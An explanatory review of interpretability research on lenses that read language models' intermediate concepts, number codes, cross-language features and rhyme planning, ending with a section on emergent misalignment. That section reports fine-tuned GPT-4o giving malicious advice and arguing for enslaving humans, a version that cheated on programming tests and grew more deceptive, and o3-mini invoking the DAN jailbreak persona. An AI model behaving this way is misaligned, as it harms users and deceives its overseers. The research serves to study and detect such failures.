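Paris = France + c

Beijing = China + c

If a model represents each capital as its country plus a fixed offset, then Beijing − Paris = China − France, and replacing "France" with "China" also replaces "Paris" with "Beijing". The model would give the new answer without an intermediate lookup. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. In Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, and swapping the answer worked better across the whole test. He believes his questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris that Qwen relates by such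 an offset. If so, we can't tell from this test whether Qwen reasons in steps.

Wang and Reid (2026) of Fin AI Research ran a larger set of experiments on the same Qwen model in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Like Anthropic, they fitted the lens to a thousand passages. Swapping one concept across several kinds of question succeeded in 42% of trials, close to the 40% for Claude, and swaps in two-step questions succeeded in 52%. These causal results match Claude's much better than Nanda's do, although a success rate alone doesn't rule out the France and Paris explanation. The capacity estimates differed greatly, at about 25 words for Claude and 0.7 for Qwen. Wang and Reid also warn that such measurements depend on the procedure, since two of their findings from a simple list of the top eight words disappeared when they used Anthropic's more careful decomposition.

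Nanda's team also found that the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence" after Qwen read ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that could have been prose. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for these phrases. Anthropic had not reported this pattern. Steering away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to notice a pun. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the double meaning of "beat", but after steering it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The team chose the prompts by hand, two for each of three kinds of task. Removing the tokens' directions instead of steering away from them had little effect. Nanda's best guess is that the tokens mark a real step in which Qwen works out what kind of text it is reading, but they could also reflect confusion without helping to resolve it.

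### Nanda's verdicts and his explanation of the shared format

Nanda separates four claims in Anthropic's paper. He is persuaded of the scientific claim that models store some intermediate results in a "cognitive space" while computing the next token, though not of every detail about how the space behaves. He also accepts the methodological claim that the logit lens and the J-lens can both read this space and that the J-lens does it better. He is only somewhat persuaded of the pragmatic claim that the J-lens helps people audit models. He expects the lens to suggest explanations an auditor had not considered, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He offers no strong opinion on the philosophical claim that the space is analogous to a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting of the four.

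A small test supports his caution about auditing. In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a reader describes using a published lens for Qwen 2.5 7B to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method that only weighed the words in the transcript scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance.

Before he saw the paper, Nanda already suspected that a cognitive space existed. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass needs to store the 7 somewhere in the residual stream. His comparison with a programmer's interface explains why a shared format for such concepts would be useful, but not how training could produce one. Any direction would work, but training would have to get all the parts of the model to use the same one.

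Nanda suggests that the output words determine which direction comes to represent a concept. On any one text, training may reinforce a fairly arbitrary direction for "basketball". But on texts that lead the model to say "basketball", the reinforced direction will tend to line up with the one that produces the word. Over many texts, these aligned contributions add up while the arbitrary ones cancel out. Nanda calls this a hypothesis and says that other arrangements are conceivable. It would explain why a lens based on output words finds intermediate concepts. It also applies to any transformer trained on text, so models from other companies should have the same structure.

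It also implies that the lens only approximates the space, since a model may well have a direction for twenty-two but no token for it.

Nanda thinks Jacobians work better than a lens trained by regression because regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, while a derivative measures the effect of the concept itself. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the two methods differ less than this suggests. It relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and describes where they diverge. The distribution of the data can determine whether they agree. Suppose a later layer computes x³ from a single number x. If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If x is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1. Activations in the J-space are far from bell-shaped,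 with most near zero and a few large, so the choice of method matters there.

### The failure on GPT-2

The clearest negative result concerns GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. An independent tester, a self-described beginner, fitted a J-lens to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and compared it with the logit lens on 60 passages, measuring how high each ranked the token that the model was about to predict. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers. In the early layers, the J-lens typically ranked it thousands of places from the top. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the logit lens ranked the token higher at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses differed by a single rank at the remaining one.

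The tester had fitted the lens on only 30 sequences, but increasing this to 150 changed almost nothing. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each sequence helped far more, improving the typical rank of the right token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, probably because a few extreme activations had been distorting the average. The J-lens still performed worse in the comparison at every layer.

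The choice of score is a bigger problem, because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token and was bad at this on Claude too. Wang and Reid found the same on Qwen, where the lens's top-ranked word 39 layers from the end matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. Yet on the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens still recovered "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, at that distance. The tester also found that a useless lens can do well on the GPT-2 score. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens matrix, the lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 passages, all filler such as commas.

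A second measurement is harder to dismiss. The J-lens averages over later positions, so it should be good at predicting the next few tokens, but on GPT-2 small it gave them probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. Most upcoming tokens in ordinary text are not concepts the model is reasoning with, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. The tester took the results to mean that the problem gets worse as models get larger. For these later tokens, however, the gap grew with distance but was smaller on GPT-2 medium than on GPT-2 small at every distance.

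The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that it fails entirely on other early models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Model size alone can't explain the GPT-2 result, because the J-lens did better than the logit lens in the middle layers of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. That test, reported in the tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, scored the lenses on intermediate concepts, and both were close to zero on poems and implied concepts. The GPT-2 experiment therefore shows that the J-lens can be a much worse predictor of text than the logit lens, but it did not test whether GPT-2 keeps intermediate concepts in a J-space.

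Among larger models, too, the advantage of the J-lens depends on the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied AI agents that abandon their answer when three peers disagree, and looked for the intermediate concept behind the original answer. In two Qwen models, the J-lens found such concepts many layers before the logit lens did. In Llama, its advantage was large when the peers agreed with the agent, but when the agent gave in, neither lens showed much before the last layers. In Gemma, the J-lens had little advantage. Agents that gave in still represented their original premise in every model, including Gemma, so that result doesn't depend on the J-lens being the better tool.

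### The R-lens and the J++ lens

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents evidence that the J-lens itself causes at least some of the noise in its early-layer results. The J-lens is computed backwards from the end of the network, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens changes this backward calculation but not the model's ordinary processing. It treats the factors that rescale an activation and the nonlinear factor in each MLP as constants, and when the network multiplies two signals, it divides credit equally between them.

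The last change in the R-lens halves the contribution of each signal when the network multiplies two signals. Suppose both signals equal x, so that at x = 3 the output is 9. The derivative of x² is 2x, or 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 6 × 3 = 18, twice the actual output. Halving the contributions reduces the 6 to 3, which gives 3 × 3 = 9.

The team compared the lenses on five kinds of prompt by checking whether the intermediate concept was among the top ten words at each layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest model of each type, but it did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size. The advantage was largest on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens.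 For Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. For the name "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens placed it below rank 1,000. Most concepts eventually appear with the J-lens too, so the R-lens is more useful for following a calculation through the layers than for detecting whether a concept is present.

These results bear on where the working memory begins, which Anthropic put at about 38% of Claude's depth. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the layers fall into two or three blocks with R-lens vectors and four or five with the J-lens, so some of the boundaries depend on which lens is used. However, reading "basketball" at layer 4 doesn't show that the model can already use the concept flexibly. The reading may only be the first trace of the model looking up who Michael Jordan is.

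To test whether models use what the R-lens shows, the team removed the direction for the intermediate concept on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, accuracy fell further than when they removed the J-lens or logit lens direction, and the effect was clearest in the largest model. This test provides better evidence than a list of words. But if the directions for "Japan" and "Tokyo" overlap, removing one would also weaken the other, the same ambiguity that affected Nanda's swaps.

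DeepSeek V4 Flash is the largest model with published results this detailed. Nanda's team also tried the J-lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Fitting the lens to four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end processors, and the readings seemed reasonable, but the team didn't check them closely. Lenses are available for many more models than anyone has tested this way. Blank has published matched pairs of lenses for eight models as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, and a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B that can identify phrases such as "New Zealand". Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, announced a public demonstration on 12 models and ready-made lenses for 36. They noticed that swaps in smaller models are easily made too strong, but they don't report success rates.

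The J++ lens comes from Anthropic's own fellowship programme. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original lens weights every position in a text equally, although some positions contribute mostly noise. They group similar activations, fit a separate Jacobian to each group, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights that in practice mostly discard the bad groups. They also adopt the R-lens changes and filter out meaningless words. The new lens still has one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens. In their tests, it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. They do not quantify the improvement in their announcement, and they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Some of the gain could come from the word filter, which would improve the list of words the lens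 produces without improving the matrix.

### How far the comparison with a global workspace holds

Anthropic ran new experiments in response to Dehaene and Naccache's first draft, so the two neuroscientists influenced the evidence they were reviewing. The test in which Claude had to avoid naming France follows a design they suggested. They also objected that nobody had shown content entering the J-space abruptly, as it enters human awareness, and that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can hold in mind. Anthropic then added the experiment with mixtures of two countries and the finding that a layer holds only one or two separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache now accept that the J-space has limited capacity, but are unsure whether its limits resemble human ones. They also accept that its content is reportable, widely available to the rest of the network, and involved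 in deliberate more than automatic processing.

Another of their proposals draws on conditioning experiments. People and animals can unconsciously learn that one event predicts another if the two overlap in time, but they need awareness when a second or two separates them. The version for Claude uses lists in which the first word determines the last; for example, lists that start with "violin" always end with "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing J-space content harms Claude's prediction of the last word when other words come in between, but not when the two words are adjacent.

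Dehaene and Naccache find that Claude has no activity that sustains itself without input, no body that produces pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of past conversations, so it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI consciousness, notes that Anthropic's result concerns a single forward pass and can't establish the recurrent processing that several theories require.

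Wang and Reid applied the lens to two recurrent models, which send activations through the same layers repeatedly. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn repeats a block of four layers, sixteen times in these tests. The researchers could read and alter unspoken concepts in both models. Ouro rebuilt its concepts in every loop, so a change had to continue through all the remaining loops to have an effect, while a change in Huginn had an effect only within about two repetitions. The researchers could steer Huginn into putting its own computed concepts into words 98% of the time, but it never reported a concept they had injected (0 of 97 trials). A workspace-like structure can therefore exist with or without this kind of recurrence. But neither model has the self-sustaining activity that Dehaene and Naccache describe in the brain, because both run for a set number of steps.

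Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI at Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities, ask how unified the J-space is. They think there is strong evidence that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. For example, concepts for arithmetic and for creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. They add that Anthropic hasn't found the specialised modules that a global workspace is supposed to serve.

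Their main worry is that the lens itself could make unrelated representations look like one system. The lens selects directions that affect later words, so their wide influence doesn't show that they work together. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports this concern by proving that averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across texts. It also shows that these directions may account for very little or very much of the variation in the activations, so the small share that Anthropic measured in Claude isn't an inevitable result of averaging.

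Butlin and colleagues see signs of unity in the limited capacity, the way one reasoning step leads to the next, and attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content. They find the attention result inconclusive because it concerns averages, and the heads may carry only some of the content. The capacity result may be an undercount, because counting J-lens vectors will miss any concepts in the model's real workspace that no token expresses.

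Even a complete workspace would leave open whether Claude has experiences. Butlin and colleagues use the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness means information is available for reasoning, action and report, which is what Anthropic's experiments test. Phenomenal consciousness means there is something it is like to be in a state. Scientists developed global workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, and these comparisons can't reveal requirements for consciousness that are present in both states. Living cells or a body might be such a requirement, in which case a workspace could be enough for experience in a human brain but not in a language model. Butlin and colleagues regard the findings as the most significant evidence of consciousness from interpretability research so far, but they raise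 their estimate only modestly and remain highly uncertain.

Dehaene and Naccache reject the idea that experience is something beyond these functions. They expect the apparent mystery to fade once researchers can explain in enough detail how conscious information is processed. If they are right, further tests of how Claude handles information could settle whether it has experiences. Butlin and colleagues consider another view possible, on which Claude could pass all of these tests without experiencing anything.

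## How models represent numbers, meanings shared across languages, and planned words

When Claude computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows that it reaches 21 partway through, but not how it adds 4 and 17. The swap experiments suggest that this addition happens outside the J-space. To explain such a step, researchers need to find out how the model stores the inputs, which parts combine them, and where the result goes. Several groups have tried to do this for addition, questions asked in different languages, and rhyming verse.

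### Adding numbers by adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open-weight models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models add two numbers between 0 and 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The two MIT researchers recorded GPT-J's activations for successive numbers and looked for patterns that repeat. They found strong repetition every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a direction along which the activation rises almost in a straight line with the size of the number. They added a period of 100, partly because our number system is decimal, and modelled the activation for a number a as

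h(a) = a·v + Σ [cos(360° × a/T)·c + sin(360° × a/T)·s], summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here v is a fixed direction in activation space, and each period T has its own fixed directions c and s. The term with v puts the numbers on a line in order of size. The cosine and sine terms put them on a circle for each period, where positions repeat every T numbers. A line combined with one circle is a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use that name for the version with four periods.

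On the circle with period 10, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 36°, so all numbers with the same units digit are at the same point. Adding the angles for 27 and 35 gives the units digit of their sum. The angle for 27 is 7 × 36° = 252°, and the angle for 35 is 5 × 36° = 180°. They add up to 432°, which is 72° after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle for 2, the units digit of 62.

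On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°. The angles for 27 and 35 are 97.2° and 126°, and their sum is 223.2°, the angle for 62. In principle this circle could give the whole answer, but an error of 4° would turn 62 into 63. The circle with period 10 tolerates errors of almost 18°, so a model can get the approximate size from one circle and the exact units digit from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for this reason. In their preliminary results, GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added numbers along the straight line.

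They call the procedure the Clock algorithm, after an earlier account of tiny transformers trained on modular arithmetic. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence that GPT-J uses the helix comes from patching. The researchers ran a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the one for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 8.34 with the real activation, 7.21 with only the fitted helix, 6.13 with a standard compression method (principal component analysis) using the same number of components, and 3.09 with a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no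 such effect. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, principal component analysis did better than the helix, so the models probably store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

The researchers did not find the operation that turns two angles into their sum. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as

cos 72° = cos 252° × cos 180° − sin 252° × sin 180° = (−0.31) × (−1) − (−0.95) × 0 = 0.31

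but they could not isolate this calculation in the network. The code for the sum also accounted for less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'. The Clock algorithm is therefore well supported as a description of what GPT-J's layers pass on to each other, but not of how the MLPs do the adding.

### Two paths to the answer in Claude

Anthropic's account of addition relies on attribution graphs. To build one, researchers replace a model's MLPs with transcoder features, run a single prompt, and calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers later features and the output. They take the attention patterns from the original run as given. The graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, so researchers test it by changing the features in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey,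 Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples come from that quarter.

For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude Haiku 3.5 splits into two paths. One works with approximate sizes, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other works with the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.

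The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, for example, it helps the model predict the year of volume 36, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature adds last digits and doesn't just respond to a familiar prompt.

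In both accounts, a model handles approximate size and the exact units digit separately. In the Clock algorithm, the model combines two digits by adding angles, using the same operation for every pair, whereas in Anthropic's account it uses something like a memorised table with separate entries for pairs of digits.

This difference may come from the tools. In a 2025 joint report on attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode warned that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training doesn't reward a transcoder for keeping similar numbers close together, so the transcoder may split a circle of digits into ten unrelated features, one for each digit. Goodfire found a similar example in its graphs of GPT-2. In the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above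 11, and some transcoder features were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. The report attributes this narrowness to the way sparse transcoders are trained.

But the opposite bias is also possible. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose sines and cosines in advance, and they couldn't isolate the step that Anthropic's table describes. They also cite a 2024 claim that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in individual neurons. One could test whether a model adds angles or uses a table by setting a number's angle halfway between two digits. If the model adds angles, the sum's angle should also fall between two digits, whereas a table would be expected to produce a whole digit.

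### Counting characters in a line

A later Anthropic study suggests that a smooth shape and a list of features can describe the same structure. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. The researchers found that the running count lies on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. A family of features divides the curve into stretches, with each feature active for a certain range of counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

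To decide whether the next word fits, the model compares its current position in the line with the width of the previous line. Attention heads do this by twisting the curves relative to each other, which gives an estimate of the space left. Other features combine this estimate with the word the model is about to write and predict a line break if the word is too long. None of this requires numbers in the J-space, which is consistent with the J-lens showing no numbers when Claude simply continued such text.

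Features such as "ends in 6" may likewise be points on one of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the line-width curve in several families of open-weight models. They wrapped long documents at fixed widths and tested how well the models predicted the line breaks. Larger models were not always better at this. They also found sparse autoencoder features whose activity rises and falls with position in the line, as expected if each feature covers one stretch of a curve. These results reproduce the task and part of the representation in other models, but they are much weaker evidence for the twisting step.

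### Number codes across model families

Models from many developers share patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports them in the embeddings of GPT-2, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi Linear. An embedding is the list of numbers a model looks up for a token before its layers process it. The patterns also appear in GloVe, a much simpler set of word vectors from 2014, and in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, which would be enough to produce the period of 10 in the counts.

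A periodic pattern therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the units digit from the code. Suppose a model represents each number by its units digit plus three times its tens digit. On average, numbers ending in 7 get a value one higher than numbers ending in 6, so the code has a pattern with period 10. But 3 and 10 both get the value 3, so no probe could distinguish their last digits.

Fu and colleagues tested when a number's units digit can be read from its embedding. They trained networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and fitted linear probes to the number embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a transformer and 78 on a network built from Gated DeltaNet, the attention substitute in Qwen 3.6. They scored no better than chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern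 was stronger than the transformer's.

The training text also mattered. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from another, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they drew every number at random by overall frequency, the score fell to chance, but the periodic pattern remained. Models evidently learn the pattern from frequencies alone and the readable digit from the contexts in which numbers appear.

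Published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters pass the probe test almost perfectly for periods 2, 5 and 10. The agreement between model families is therefore real, though the periodic patterns alone were poor evidence for it. Patching experiments also provide evidence that models use these codes to add, but they cover far fewer models.

*Convergent Evolution* also offers an explanation for the shared periods. The team trained transformers only on addition, with up to three digits per token. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the model had to compute each three-digit group of the answer separately, dropping any thousands digit, and it learned readable codes for periods 2, 5 and 10. When each number fitted into one token, the codes varied with the training algorithm and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. Training on base-15 numbers produced periods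 of 3, 5 and 15 instead. Models from different companies may therefore share these periods because they learn from decimal text and split numbers in similar ways.

### The same features for several languages

Anthropic has asked whether Claude contains separate French and Chinese versions or whether the languages share a core. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for "large", and other features that track the language determined which language the answer was in. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

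The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap worked only when the team made the new features about four times as strong as normal. The experiment shows that the three languages can use the same features, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly those features act in an ordinary run.

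To see how general this is, the team compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They measured the overlap in each pair by dividing the number of features active in both texts by the number active in at least one. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle, where it was well above the overlap for unrelated paragraphs. It was also higher in Haiku 3.5 than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French.

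The evidence from other models is patchier. The joint report includes a graph of Gemma 2 2B answering the French version of the question about opposites, but a graph of one prompt can't measure how much two languages share. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on Spanish prompts, such as one asking which sea animal has eight tentacles. Before the model wrote the article "el", features for "pulpo" (octopus) were active, and the same features responded to the English word. The study isn't fully independent of Anthropic, since Ameisen works there and Hanna did the work in the company's fellowship programme. Separately trained monolingual models can be aligned, which shows that different languages can produce similar arrangements without a shared network. This makes shared features within one network less surprising.

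Researchers disagree about whether the shared form leans towards English. According to Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Schut and colleagues found that models favour English representations, while Wendler and colleagues found multilingual representations that are closest to English. Haiku 3.5 seems to fit the second description. Its features for "large" are active in all three languages, but they connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages. Those words depend more on features for saying a word in a particular language. English quotation marks also suppress features that would otherwise hold back the English answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that English is the default output of a multilingual representation.

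If they are right, part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. A tool that reads activations through output words, such as the logit lens, will tend to list English words when a feature's connections to English are strongest, even if the feature is equally active for every language. The Spanish result in Qwen3 has a similar weakness, because a language-neutral feature will look English if most of the texts used to label it are in English. The default language may also depend on the training data. When Nanda's team read Qwen 3.6 with the J-lens, Chinese phrases appeared while the model was processing ambiguous English text.

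### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku 3.5 represented possible rhymes before it began writing the line that would end with one. They gave the model a first line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to improvise by writing most of the line and then choosing a last word that fit.

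When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model switched to "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. Steering at any other token had no effect on the final word. In another test, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about a reader's shelves ended "vibrant and green". However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

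Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if a representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it (backward planning). For example, after the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching off such features made "an" less likely. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so the planned-word features seem to act through intermediate features for choosing the article.

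The evidence of planning was weaker in rhyming couplets. Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, but the graphs showed little planning at the start of the second line. Features that mark the approaching end of the line became active late in the second line and directed attention back to the end of the first, where the model picked up the sound it needed. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound at the end of the first line, the largest model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from the new line and asked the steered model to complete it. The model produced the new rhyme no more often than when they gave it the original line, so it had not chosen the earlier words to set up the new rhyme. They found some planning over short distances, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

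*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on the same carrot line. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the study found no sign that the model had chosen "habit" in advance. Unlike in Claude, suppressing the "habit" features didn't change the earlier words in the line.

In the widest search for planned words, *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families. They trained probes to predict the final word of a couplet from activations at different positions in the text. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. But attention may have copied the rhyme to the line break from the word before it, without any later step using it.

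The two Stanford researchers therefore patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. They did this separately at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme. Replacing the activations at all layers gave these results:

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
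| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relies on what it stores at the line break. Patching one layer at a time shows that, at around layer 30, the effect of the rhyme word drops sharply and that of the line break rises. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched only the route through these heads, the model used the new rhyme in 57% of cases, close to the 63% for the best single layer. They tested only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, but an experiment with steering vectors on a larger set gave the same pattern.

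These results agree with those of other groups that used different methods. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used steering vectors and found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters depend on the rhyme word itself. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs show Qwen3 drawing on the first line, and Nanda's team could not reproduce Anthropic's swaps of planned rhymes with the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. A fault in any one tool is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on Qwen.

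Neither size nor tokenization alone can explain why Gemma 3 27B differs. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and doesn't use the line break. Gemma splits the comma and the line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but the smaller Gemma models also split them and show no handover. Ma and Rui scored only whether the line ended in the new rhyme, so it is unclear whether Gemma 3 27B also chooses the earlier words to suit the rhyme, as Claude did for "rabbit".

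## Representations of character traits and emotions

A character trait can affect everything a model writes. Much of the evidence that models represent such traits comes from a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even argued for enslaving humans. This effect, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general, is known as emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey, conducted before the result was published, in which experts failed to predict it.

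Training data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

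The effect also appeared when the team rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers instead of showing it examples. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so the team suspects that the training draws on something the model already represents.

### A toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 prompts that invite bad behaviour, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. Then they steered the original model with each of 1,000 promising features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

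The feature with the strongest effect, number 10 in the ranking, is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks (prompts that use role-play to try to get around a model's safety training). The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Many of the other nine relate to sarcasm, such as long satirical passages of bad advice.

The team chose these ten features because adding them causes misalignment, so that effect isn't surprising. Two other results are more informative. Steering the fine-tuned models away from the toxic persona feature suppressed their misalignment, and the change in that feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison.

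Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Imitating a character who gives reckless advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other behaviours. The written reasoning of o3-mini fits this account. Before the training that rewarded wrong answers, it often mentioned the model's role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak.

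No single feature explains all of the bad behaviour, however. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features reduced its factual accuracy. Different fine-tuning datasets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

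The toxic persona feature may give early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, misalignment appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%. Its activity also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That version scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests. The misalignment was easy to reverse. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time.

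### Personas and shared directions in open-weight models

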